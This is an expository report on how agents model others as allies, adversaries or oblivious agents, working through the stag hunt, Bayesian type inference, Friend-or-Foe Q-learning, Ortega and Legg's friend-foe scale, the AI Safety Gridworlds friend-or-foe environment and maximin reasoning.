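# Modelling other agents as allies, adversaries or oblivious agents, and how prior beliefs about agent types shape behaviour

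## What it means to model another agent

Modelling another agent means forming beliefs about it and acting on them. A driver does this when she judges whether the car at the junction will give way, and so does a trading program that estimates how a rival will bid. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes part of an interaction's observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goals or its broad class of behaviour. Much of the early research dealt with chess and similar contests, and many researchers still call the activity "opponent modelling" even when the other agent is a teammate.

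The modeller is the agent that forms beliefs about the other. The other agent is its co-player or, if the two have never met, a stranger. A stranger might want the modeller to fail, want it to succeed, or be oblivious to it, and the modeller has to choose an action before it knows which.

### Payoffs and best responses

Game theory describes an encounter by its players, the actions open to each of them and, for each player, a utility function that assigns a number, called a payoff, to every outcome (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). A payoff can reflect more than selfish gain. A player who cares about someone else has a higher payoff when that person does well, which is how the theory can represent an ally.

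A strategy is a plan that gives an action for every situation the player could face, and it may include choosing at random. If both players move once and simultaneously, a strategy amounts to a single choice. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the player believes about the other. Expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Because a best response depends on the player's beliefs rather than the facts, a player with false beliefs about the other can choose a best response and still lose heavily.

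### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to cooperate with the other by keeping silent or to defect by testifying. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the prison story for an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). With the usual payoffs, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

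In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other prisoner cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). It is therefore the best response whatever a player believes about the other prisoner, and a player needs to know only its own payoffs to work this out. If both defect, each gets 1, but each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

The stag hunt is less famous but more useful here. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes it from Rousseau's remark about hunters who desert a deer hunt when a hare runs past. A hunter who hunts stag gets a payoff of 4 if the other hunter does too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who hunts hare always gets 3.

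| Modeller's choice | Payoff if the other cooperates or hunts stag | Payoff if the other defects or hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, the modeller's best move depends on what it believes the other player will do. If it thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4q, which beats the certain 3 from hunting hare only when q is above three quarters. A pessimist will therefore hunt hare, and so, as Skyrms points out, will a player who thinks the other's two moves are equally likely. Two hunters who bear each other no ill will can easily end up with 3 each instead of 4 because they don't trust each other enough to hunt stag.

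A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when the players expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, so that a pair plays 2.5 rounds on average, and that only two strategies are available. A player can always defect, or can play what Skyrms calls Trigger, which is to cooperate until the co-player defects and to defect from then on. Two Trigger players each get 3 a round, or 7.5 in all. A constant defector who meets a Trigger player gets 5 in the first round and 1 a round afterwards, or 6.5 in all, while the Trigger player gets 1.5. Two constant defectors get 2.5 each. Each strategy is therefore the best response to itself, as in a stag hunt. Skyrms makes the argument with slightly different payoffs. With the payoffs used here, a modeller should play Trigger only if it thinks its co-player is more likely than not to do the same.

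### Three strangers in the stag hunt

In a blog post, Alek Westover describes three ways computer scientists represent the second player in a game. An adversary watches the first player's moves and tries to make that player lose. An oblivious player fixes its moves in advance, without looking at what the first player does. An ally is glad when the first player does well and may go out of its way to help. These loose descriptions are enough to predict how each type would behave in the stag hunt.

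An ally hunts stag, because this raises the modeller's payoff from 0 to 4 if the modeller is also hunting stag and does no harm if the modeller is hunting hare. An adversary hunts hare, because this lowers a stag-hunting modeller's payoff from 4 to 0, and nothing the adversary does can hurt a modeller who is hunting hare. Suppose the oblivious agent hunts stag half the time, whatever the modeller does or plans.

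| Stranger | Modeller's expected payoff from stag | Modeller's payoff from hare | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 4 | 3 | Stag |
| Adversary | 0 | 3 | Hare |
| Oblivious agent | 2 | 3 | Hare |

The best choice depends on who the stranger is. Hunting hare beside an ally earns 1 less than the better option, while hunting stag beside an adversary earns 3 less. For an oblivious agent, the best choice depends on the odds of its coin. If it hunted stag nine times in ten, stag would be the better choice, with an expected payoff of 3.6 against 3 for hare. An oblivious agent's behaviour does not react to the modeller, but it may still happen to suit the modeller.

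In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the same three strangers make no difference to what the modeller should do. It does best to defect against an ally who cooperates, against an adversary who defects and against an agent who tosses a coin. Only the payoff it can expect changes, from 5 to 1 to 3. (A modeller that also cares how the ally fares has different payoffs and is really playing some other game.)

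In the stag hunt, a player should respond to an adversary and a coin-tosser in the same way, but this is not true of every game. In a small browser game by arjunbazinga, an agent hides a reward in one of two boxes and a penalty in the other, and the player picks a box. A random agent places the reward by chance, so no plan beats any other. A friendly agent predicts the player's pick from earlier picks and puts the reward there, so the player should be as predictable as possible by clicking the same box every time. A hostile agent makes the same prediction but puts the reward in the other box, so clicking the same box keeps losing. A player who has worked out how the hostile agent predicts can do better than by picking at random. If the agent relies mostly on the latest pick, a player who alternates between the boxes finds the reward every time after the first.

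### Harsanyi's types

An agent that meets a stranger does not know the stranger's type, and for a long time game theorists had no workable way to model this uncertainty. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed the difficulty to a regress. Player A's best choice depends on what A believes about player B's payoffs. It also depends on what A believes B believes about A's payoffs, because that belief will affect B's choice, and then on what A believes about B's beliefs about A's beliefs, and so on without end.

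Harsanyi cut the regress short by combining everything private about a player into the player's type, which records its payoffs and its beliefs about the others. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much its rival knows about it. A firm's type is one particular combination of costs, resources and information. In the model, a lottery draws the two competitors from a population containing firms of every type before play begins. Each firm sees its own type but not its rival's, and both know the odds of the lottery. From those odds and its own type, each firm works out how likely it is to face each type of rival, and chooses the action that maximises its expected payoff. A strategy becomes a rule that assigns an action to each type the player could be. This converts uncertainty about which game is being played into uncertainty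 about the result of a draw, which game theorists already knew how to handle. Harsanyi received the economics prize in 1994, and the Nobel organisation's page *John C. Harsanyi* describes this work as a theoretical foundation for the economics of information.

The weak point of Harsanyi's model is its assumption that everyone knows the probability of each type. Reinhard Selten, who contributed to the model, told Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015, *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*) that this assumption was controversial at the time. It is hard to defend for true strangers, since neither has been told what fraction of strangers are allies. Albrecht and colleagues want to control one program among others whose behaviour is unknown, and they drop the assumption. Their modeller has a list of types and a probability for each, but the other agents need not share those probabilities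 or reason about types at all. They also treat a type as a black box that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for every available action, which they consider consistent with Harsanyi's definition.

In this broader sense, a type is a hypothesis that specifies how an agent will act in every situation, sometimes based on goals the agent is assumed to have. All three strangers in the stag hunt count as types, including the coin-tosser, which has no goal that would explain its behaviour.

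### Bayes' rule

The probabilities that the modeller gives to the types before it has seen the co-player act are its prior. Once the co-player acts, Bayes' rule converts the prior into a posterior. The modeller multiplies each type's prior probability by the probability which that type gave to the observed action, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After several actions it multiplies by the probability of each in turn. *E-HBA* (2019), a paper on planning against players of unknown type, gives the rule in a form equivalent to this:

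Pr(θ | H) = η × P(θ) × π(a₀ | θ) × π(a₁ | θ) × …

Here θ is a type, H is the history of play, P(θ) is the prior, π(a | θ) is the probability that an agent of type θ would take action a at that point in the history, and η is the rescaling constant.

Suppose a modeller considers only two types of hunter, an ally who always hunts stag and a coin-tosser who hunts stag or hare with equal probability, and gives each a prior of 1/2. If the stranger hunts stag, multiplying each prior by the probability of that choice gives 1/2 for the ally and 1/4 for the coin-tosser, so the posterior for the ally is 2/3. A second stag raises it to 4/5. A single hare at any point reduces it to zero permanently, because this ally type never hunts hare. If the modeller thinks that real allies sometimes hunt hare by mistake, it has to include that possibility in the ally type beforehand.

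### What an agent wants and what it will do

"Ally" and "adversary" describe what another agent wants, while "oblivious" describes only how it behaves. Beliefs about wants and beliefs about behaviour are easy to confuse, and research methods can be divided in the same way. Some of the methods that Albrecht and Stone survey fit a model directly to the agent's past actions. Others assume that the agent is maximising some utility function and infer that function from its actions.

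When a modeller chooses a best response, all that matters about the other agent is how it is likely to act. Once the modeller has a probability that the other hunter will go for the stag, the hunter's motives add nothing. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that other agents' utilities matter to an agent only as evidence about how they will act. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued similarly that in a game played once, a player can average out all its opinions except the one about its opponent's behaviour. Harsanyi (1982), in a reply with the same title, objected that they were throwing away valuable information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

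The two positions conflict less than the exchange suggests. Kadane and Larkey are right that a player needs probabilities for the other player's actions in order to choose. Harsanyi's objection concerns where those probabilities come from, and when the other player is a stranger with no record, an assumption about their goals may be the only basis available.

Knowing an agent's goals also helps to predict its behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose a stranger hunts hare. It could be an adversary, a coin-tosser that hunts hare half the time, or an ordinary hunter with the standard payoffs who wishes nobody ill but doubts that the modeller will hunt stag. If the modeller then makes a credible promise to hunt stag, the doubtful hunter switches to stag, because its payoff would be 4 rather than 3. The adversary keeps hunting hare, and the coin-tosser keeps tossing. The modeller could not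 have distinguished the three after seeing the stranger hunt hare once, but a correct belief about the stranger's goals, or lack of them, would have let the modeller predict how it would respond to the promise.

Inferring an agent's motives from its actions is therefore unreliable. Albrecht and Stone observe that the same action can suggest different things depending on whether one assumes common or conflicting goals. Even known goals don't always determine an agent's actions. The doubtful hunter's payoffs, for example, are compatible with hunting either animal.

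### Four views of the stranger

A modeller can approach a stranger in four main ways. It can assume an adversary and choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. It can assume an oblivious agent and treat the stranger's behaviour as part of the environment, to be measured and predicted. It can assume an ally and accept some risk for gains that require both to cooperate. Or it can spread its belief over several types and choose the plan with the highest expected payoff. Which approach is wisest depends on several disputed questions. Does experience correct a wrong prior, or does a modeller that hunts hare out of suspicion in a stag hunt never learn that the stranger would have joined it for the stag? Can an adversary gain by posing as an ally long enough to win trust? Do agents that infer each other's types come to cooperate, or do they get better at exploiting one another? Is a modeller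 justified in treating its own inclination as evidence of what a similar agent will choose? If so, even the case for defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would be in doubt.

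## How allies, adversaries and oblivious agents are defined

Everyday descriptions of an ally or an adversary are enough to solve the stag hunt by hand, but a learning algorithm needs more exact definitions. Some researchers define the other agent by whether it reacts to the modeller's past moves, some by which outcome the modeller should plan for, and some by how its behaviour changes once it knows the modeller's strategy. An agent can be oblivious under one definition and hostile under another.

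### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Theorists of online learning study a player that chooses one action per round and then suffers a loss set by an opponent. They call the opponent the adversary whatever its intentions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, classify adversaries by what the loss can depend on. Write xₜ for the player's action in round t and fₜ for the function that gives its loss in that round. For an adaptive adversary, fₜ can depend on everything the player has done so far. An adversary is oblivious if the earlier actions make no difference, so that

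fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) = fₜ(x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁, xₜ)

for any two histories of play that end in the same action xₜ.

Some adversaries fall between oblivious and fully adaptive. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time. If she trades small amounts, her purchases have no measurable effect on prices, so the market is oblivious to her. If she also pays a fixed commission on each trade, her loss today depends on which stock she held yesterday, and the market becomes an adversary with a memory of one round. Other adversaries remember the last m actions, and an unrestricted adaptive adversary remembers them all. The more the adversary remembers, the less a learner can guarantee when its losses are measured by policy regret, which Arora and colleagues proposed because the standard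 measure ignores how an opponent would have reacted to different play. Researchers are still studying the size of the gap in particular settings. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, ask how much more loss an adaptive adversary can cause than an oblivious one when a program is learning to sort items into classes.

An adaptive adversary's plan depends on what the player does, unlike an oblivious adversary's. Both can settle their plans before the game starts, because an adaptive adversary can write down in advance how it will respond to each possible sequence of actions.

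An adaptive adversary also doesn't have to be hostile. Arora and colleagues allow it to play any strategy, including ones far from the most malicious. An ally that watches and rewards the player's habits is therefore an "adaptive adversary". The definition depends on whether an agent reacts to the player, not on whether the reaction helps or hurts.

The textbook appendix *Types of Adversaries and Their Relationships* defines an oblivious adversary of a randomised algorithm as one that knows the probabilities of the algorithm's choices but not the outcomes of its random draws. Such an adversary can still plan against the algorithm's strategy. If the algorithm uses no randomness, the adversary can work out every move in advance and prepare the worst possible sequence of inputs, so randomising is the algorithm's only protection. The coin-tossing hunter in the stag hunt is oblivious in a stronger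 sense, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the modeller's actions or plans. The rest of this report uses "oblivious agent" in that stronger sense.

### Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, built the distinction between allies and adversaries into a learning rule. The starting point is Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward it can expect after a given action in a given state of the world. When there is a second player, the estimate has to cover both players' actions, a₁ for the learner and a₂ for the other. After each step the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

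Q(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − λ) Q(s, a₁, a₂) + λ [r + γ V(s′)]

Here s is the state, r the reward just received, λ the learning rate, γ a discount on future rewards and V(s′) the value of the state that comes next. The difficulty lies in V, because what a state is worth depends on what the other player will do there. Littman's algorithm has two ways to calculate it:

Friend: V(s) = max over a₁ and a₂ of Q(s, a₁, a₂)

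Foe: V(s) = max over p of [min over a₂ of Σ p(a₁) Q(s, a₁, a₂)]

Under the Friend rule, the learner assumes that the pair will take whichever joint action is best for the learner. Under the Foe rule, it chooses probabilities for its own actions to maximise its expected payoff against the other player's most damaging reply, and this payoff is called the maximin value. If the stag hunt is treated as a single state, a learner using the Friend rule values it at 4 and hunts stag, while one using the Foe rule values it at 3 and hunts hare.

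The learner's designer labels each of the other players a friend or a foe beforehand, so the learner does not work out for itself which rule applies. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Critical Survey*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) therefore prefer to regard Friend-or-Foe as two algorithms, each for its own class of games. The Friend class contains games in which some joint action gives every player at least as much as any other joint action. The Foe class contains games with a saddle point, an equilibrium at which neither player loses if the other deviates.

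Convergence results are strongest at the two extremes. The Foe rule is the same as an earlier method called minimax-Q. Littman and Szepesvári proved in 1996 that its estimates converge to the correct values in any zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, as long as the learner keeps trying every action indefinitely and its learning rate meets some standard conditions. For other games, the comparison is with Nash-Q, the method Littman was reinterpreting. Hu and Wellman (2003) set it out in full in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. A Nash-Q learner values each state by an equilibrium of the game that its current estimates define. The proof that it converges to the correct values in the Friend and Foe classes requires those estimates to define a game of the right class at every step of learning. Shoham and colleagues thought this condition extremely unlikely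 to hold and hard to verify in advance.

The conditions may be stricter than necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two small grid games in which its intermediate estimates violated the conditions. The algorithm always converged in the game with one equilibrium but sometimes failed to in the game with three. Proofs, though, have tended to stay close to the purely competitive and purely cooperative cases. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, proved convergence for zero-sum and common-interest games, and *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) has a result for the same two kinds of game when learners observe only their own payoffs.

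A designer can't always tell from the payoffs whether to label another agent an ally or an adversary. The stag hunt fits both labels, and they lead to different actions. It fits the ally label because two stag hunters get 4 each, the most that either can get. It fits the adversary label because two hare hunters are at a saddle point, where neither is worse off if the other switches to stag.

Even a correct "friend" label may not be enough. Suppose a friend must hide a reward in one of two boxes and the learner gets 1 for opening the right one. There are two best joint actions, both left and both right, and the Friend rule values the state at 1 without settling which of them the pair will choose. Shoham and colleagues object that players in this position need an oracle to coordinate them, which makes it hard to see why they are using learning to coordinate at all. The rule also takes account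 of nobody's payoffs but the learner's. In the prisoner's dilemma it values the game at 5, the payoff for defecting against a friend who goes on cooperating. (The game is outside the Friend class, since no joint action is best for both prisoners.)

### A scale from foe to friend

Littman's learner has only two options, friend and foe. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) places both on a continuous scale, with indifference in the middle. It starts from the idea that a reactive environment has privileged information about the modeller's private strategy, gained from experience or by "spying". The environment is anything the modeller interacts with, whether another agent or a slot machine. The private strategy consists of the probabilities with which the modeller will choose its actions, so the privileged information might reveal that the modeller is about to toss a coin, but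 not how the coin will land.

Each side has a baseline strategy, Q, which is how it would behave without any such information, and a strategy P that it in fact plays. (Ortega and Legg call the baseline a prior, but it is a habit of behaviour, whereas the prior of the previous section was a belief about types.) Write X for the modeller's action, Z for the environment's and U for the modeller's payoff. Both sides then act on one objective:

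J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The first term is the modeller's expected payoff. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when P equals Q and grows as they differ more. The second term therefore penalises the modeller for departing from its baseline, and the third penalises the environment for departing from its own.

The sign of β determines whether the environment is an ally or an adversary. The environment chooses its strategy to maximise J, as the modeller does, if β is positive, and to minimise J if β is negative. The third term also changes sign, so that an environment minimising J is still penalised for departing from the baseline. In this adversarial case, the minimax theorem guarantees that it makes no difference which side chooses first.

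The size of β determines how strongly the environment reacts. When β is close to zero, any departure is penalised so heavily that the environment stays near its baseline, and at exactly zero it is indifferent. When β is large in either direction, the environment can adopt almost any behaviour that serves its objective. The parameter α has the same effect on the modeller, which stays at its baseline when α is zero.

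From this objective Ortega and Legg derive the environment's best response to a given strategy of the modeller:

P(z) = Q(z) exp(β U(z)) / N, where U(z) = Σ P(x) U(x, z)

U(z) is the modeller's expected payoff if the environment does z, and N rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Distributions of this form are called Gibbs distributions. The environment starts from its baseline and gives extra weight to actions that help the modeller if β is positive, or to actions that hurt it if β is negative. The modeller's best response has the same form, with α in place of β. Ortega and Legg prove that there is always a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and they compute it by gradually moving both strategies towards their best responses.

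### Why predictability helps with an ally and hurts with an adversary

Ortega and Legg's first experiment uses a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. In each round the machine puts a reward behind one arm, and the modeller gets 1 if it pulls that arm and 0 otherwise. An indifferent machine follows the baseline probabilities, which are 0.4 for the first arm and 0.6 for the second.

Suppose β is 1 and the modeller is certain to pull arm 1. Then U(z) is 1 if the reward is behind arm 1 and 0 if it is behind arm 2. The weights are 0.4 × e, or 1.09, for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, so the machine puts the reward behind arm 1 with probability 1.09/1.69, or 0.64. If the modeller is certain to pull arm 2, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.80 for arm 2. A modeller that pulls each arm 500 times by a fixed rule therefore finds the reward with an average probability of 0.72.

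| Bandit | β | Reward rate when certain to pull arm 1 | Reward rate when certain to pull arm 2 | Each arm 500 times by a fixed rule | Fair coin each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The fixed rule and the coin pull each arm about equally often, yet they earn very different amounts from any bandit that reacts. A modeller that tosses a coin is right half the time wherever the reward is, so the bandit cannot change its expected payoff by moving the reward. If the modeller is certain to pull arm 1, its expected payoff rises and falls one for one with the probability that the bandit puts the reward there. Being predictable is therefore worthwhile with an ally but dangerous with an adversary, because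 it lets the other agent raise or lower the modeller's payoff.

Choosing an arm by tossing a fair coin is safe in this game, but it isn't optimal against most of these bandits. Always pulling arm 2 earns 0.60 from the indifferent bandit and 0.80 from the friendly one. Even against the adversarial bandit with β at −1, choosing arm 2 at random with probability 0.6 earns about 0.51, because the bandit has to depart from its baseline to lower the reward for favouring arm 2.

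The second experiment shows that the modeller's best strategy depends on how friendly the other side is, not only on whether it is friendly. Ortega and Legg gave a bandit four arms with payoffs drawn from truncated bell curves. The average payoffs rose from −0.2 to 0.2 across the arms while the standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest average was also the least variable. They then varied β from −3 (adversarial) to 3 (friendly). When β was near zero, the best strategy was mostly to pull the arm with the highest average. Against adversaries, the modeller had to spread its pulls at random. With friends, it did best by committing to one arm, but as β grew, the best choice shifted to an arm with a lower average and a higher variance.

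The reason is that a friend can improve a noisy arm cheaply. High payoffs are already fairly common on it, and raising its average is a small departure from the baseline. With ordinary, untruncated bell curves and independent arms, the Gibbs formula has a simple consequence. A modeller that pulls arm i with probability pᵢ can expect

Σ pᵢ μᵢ + β Σ pᵢ² σᵢ²

where μᵢ is the arm's baseline average and σᵢ its standard deviation. At β = 0.5, committing to the steadiest arm is worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.7, while committing to the noisiest is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 4, or 1.8. The squared probabilities also account for the results on predictability. Their sum is large when the modeller concentrates on one arm and small when it spreads its pulls, so concentration pays when β is positive and spreading pays when it is negative.

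Both the single scale and the bell-curve case come from an earlier paper, *Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015), which solved for the modeller's best long-run strategy. In the friendly limit, the arm with the highest variance is the best choice. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that estimates each arm's average and adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried, did not settle on the best strategy. In the paper's simulations, a learner that kept a probability distribution over the attitude parameter and updated it on each reward quickly found the true value.

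Ortega and Legg also tried the model on a classifier, a program that uses a line to divide 25 points on a grid into two classes. The environment chose the correct labels. When the classifier was fixed, the environment changed labels close to the line at β = −0.1 and flipped nearly all the labels at β = −1. A classifier that could react did much better against the same adversarial environment by randomising slightly. With a friendly environment, the two sides converged on a sharp boundary that got almost every label right.

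### Testing whether an environment reacts

When a modeller doesn't know β, one method Ortega and Legg propose for detecting it is to estimate the mutual information I(π; z | x), which measures how much the modeller's private strategy π reveals about the environment's action z once the modeller's action x is known. It is zero when the environment does not react.

In the two-armed bandit, for example, suppose two modellers both pull arm 1 in some round, the first because it was certain to and the second because of a coin flip. An indifferent machine has put the reward there with probability 0.40 in both cases, while the friendly machine has done so with probability 0.64 for the first modeller and 0.40 for the second. The modellers' visible actions are the same, so if the placement differs systematically, the machine must have had information about their strategies.

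Friends and foes both give a positive result on the test, so the modeller has to look at its own payoffs to tell them apart. It must also vary its strategy so that the environment's behaviour has something to correlate with, and it needs many rounds, during which it has to assume that the environment's attitude stays the same. Some strategies produce no evidence. For example, a modeller that is certain to hunt hare in the stag hunt gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. In Ortega and Legg's model, a friend and a foe with the same baseline would then behave identically, because neither would gain by departing from it.

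### The friend or foe gridworld

The best-known practical test of these ideas is the "friend or foe" environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of simple grid environments. The two-box browser game described earlier is modelled on it. A learning agent walks through a room to one of two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. As in that game, a friend, a foe or chance decides where the reward goes, and each has its own room. The friend and the foe both predict the agent's choice from its past choices, giving recent ones more weight. This makes them adaptive adversaries in the online-learning sense, but they have to infer the agent's strategy, whereas Ortega and Legg's bandits have direct access to it.

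Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each room. A2C, which learns a probability for each action, learned a randomised strategy and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and takes the best, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. It did well with the friend and, in most runs, with the random placement. In the foe's room, it learned to walk into the wall and wait for a random move to carry it left or right. This worked tolerably until the training schedule had cut random moves to about one in a hundred. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) used the same environment and also found that plain Q-learning falls short against the foe.

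These results concern two old algorithms, which were held to a modest standard. Neither had a memory, so Leike and colleagues compared them with the best strategy that stays the same from round to round. A player with a memory can do better against the foe, as in the browser game. The experiment was meant to study how an agent detects friendly and hostile intentions and adapts to them, but it tested only the adaptation. The algorithms trained in each room separately, so they adapted to one kind of environment at a time and never had to tell a friend from a foe.

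### What the definitions leave out

None of these definitions covers an agent that means well but is incompetent. A friend who tries to put the reward where the modeller will look, but confuses left with right, has a negative β on Ortega and Legg's scale, as a foe does. A friend who can't predict the modeller at all has a β of zero. Ortega and Legg accept that an agent counts as indifferent whether it doesn't try to affect the payoff or lacks the reasoning power to do so. The size of β combines how much the other agent cares, how much it knows and how capable it is.

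This hardly matters for choosing a single action, since the modeller only needs to predict where the reward will be. It matters a good deal if the modeller can correct the other agent's mistake. Telling a confused friend which box is which would make it useful, but telling an equally confused adversary would make it more dangerous.

Judging other agents purely by their effects can class agents that mean no harm as adversaries. In *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang and Parasuraman (2023) call another agent an adversary if its presence increases a robot's needs, such as safety and energy, friendly if it reduces them and neutral if it does neither. Under this definition a clumsy teammate is an adversary. So is a rock, as Yang and Parasuraman acknowledge, because the robot uses energy going round it. They therefore distinguish intentional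 adversaries from unintentional ones, which requires judging motive as well as effects.

Agents that simply pursue their own interests fit Ortega and Legg's model no better. Its environment has no payoffs of its own and acts only to raise or lower the modeller's, whereas an ordinary stag hunter wants food for himself. He hunts stag when he expects the modeller to do so and hare when he doesn't, so a modeller that measured his reactions would find a positive β and conclude that he was a friend. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same man defects whatever the modeller plans to do. The β measured in one game doesn't predict his behaviour in the other, because he acts on his own payoffs rather than on his attitude to the modeller.

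## The case for assuming an adversary

A modeller that assumes a stranger is an adversary picks the maximin plan, the one whose worst possible payoff is highest. It can find this plan using only the rules of the game and its own payoffs, so it can't be misled by wrong beliefs about what the stranger wants or believes, or about how many strangers are friendly. Whoever the stranger is, the modeller can expect at least the payoff it calculated, a guarantee it would not have if it played a best response to a belief about the stranger.

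### The minimax theorem

Assuming an adversary works well in matching pennies, a simple game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The modeller wins 1 from its opponent if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If the modeller shows heads with probability x, its expected payoff is 2x − 1 against heads and 1 − 2x against tails. One of these is negative unless x is one half, when both are zero. The maximin plan is therefore to toss the coin, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.

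The opponent can make the same calculation from its own side. By tossing its coin too, it holds the modeller to 0 whatever the modeller does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations agree in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves:

max over s of [min over t of u(s, t)] = min over t of [max over s of u(s, t)]

Here s is the modeller's strategy, t is the opponent's, and u(s, t) is the modeller's expected payoff. The left side is the highest expected payoff the modeller can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest to which the opponent can limit it. Game theorists call this common number the value of the game. The theorem relies on randomising. If both players had to choose one side of the coin, the modeller could guarantee itself only −1, and the opponent could limit it only to +1.

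No plan can guarantee more than the value of the game, because a competent opponent can hold the modeller to it. The opponent will also want to, because in a zero-sum game it can raise its own payoff only by lowering the modeller's. The modeller doesn't need to keep its plan secret, and could announce that it was going to toss a fair coin without losing anything.

In a zero-sum game, a pair of maximin strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best response to the other, and poker researchers usually speak of equilibrium play. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, was an attempt to get as close to equilibrium as possible, as Jeary and Turrini explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023). Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, ran a near-equilibrium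 program called CFR5 against seven other programs at the limit version of the game. With no information about any of them it beat all seven, by an average of 64 millibets per hand. (A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.)

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 70 per cent of the time. A modeller that always shows heads earns 0.4 a round, while one that tosses a coin earns 0. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best of Both Worlds* that in a symmetric zero-sum game, a maximin strategy that uses every available action wins nothing on average, however badly the opponent plays. But a modeller that always shows heads loses 1 a round once the opponent notices and switches to tails.

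Maximin's losses are harder to defend in the stag hunt, which is not zero-sum. A maximin player, like a learner using Littman's Foe rule, always hunts hare, and gives up 1 in every round it plays with an ally. In matching pennies, a sensible opponent would eventually take away the extra 0.4, but a sensible stag hunter has no reason to take away the extra 1, because he would lose 1 himself by abandoning a partner who was hunting stag. Ganzfried's *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) criticises maximin in general for treating other agents as trying to minimise the modeller's payoff even when that is against their own interest, which results in exceedingly conservative play.

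### The worst case over a set of beliefs

People who find the adversarial view attractive have mostly responded by shrinking the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, supplied the standard version. Their decision-maker has a set C of probability distributions rather than a single one, and rates each option by its lowest expected utility over the set:

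J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

The usual motivation is an example from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because anyone who thought red unlikely there should prefer the second urn when black wins. Someone who considers every proportion of red from 30 to 70 per cent possible, and judges each bet by its worst case, gives either bet on the second urn only a 30 per cent chance of winning.

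Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, most of them standard, such as transitivity. Of the others, uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Certainty-independence means that mixing two gambles with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one a person prefers. Anyone who satisfies all the conditions acts as if they had such a set, and their preferences determine which set it is, unless they are indifferent between everything.

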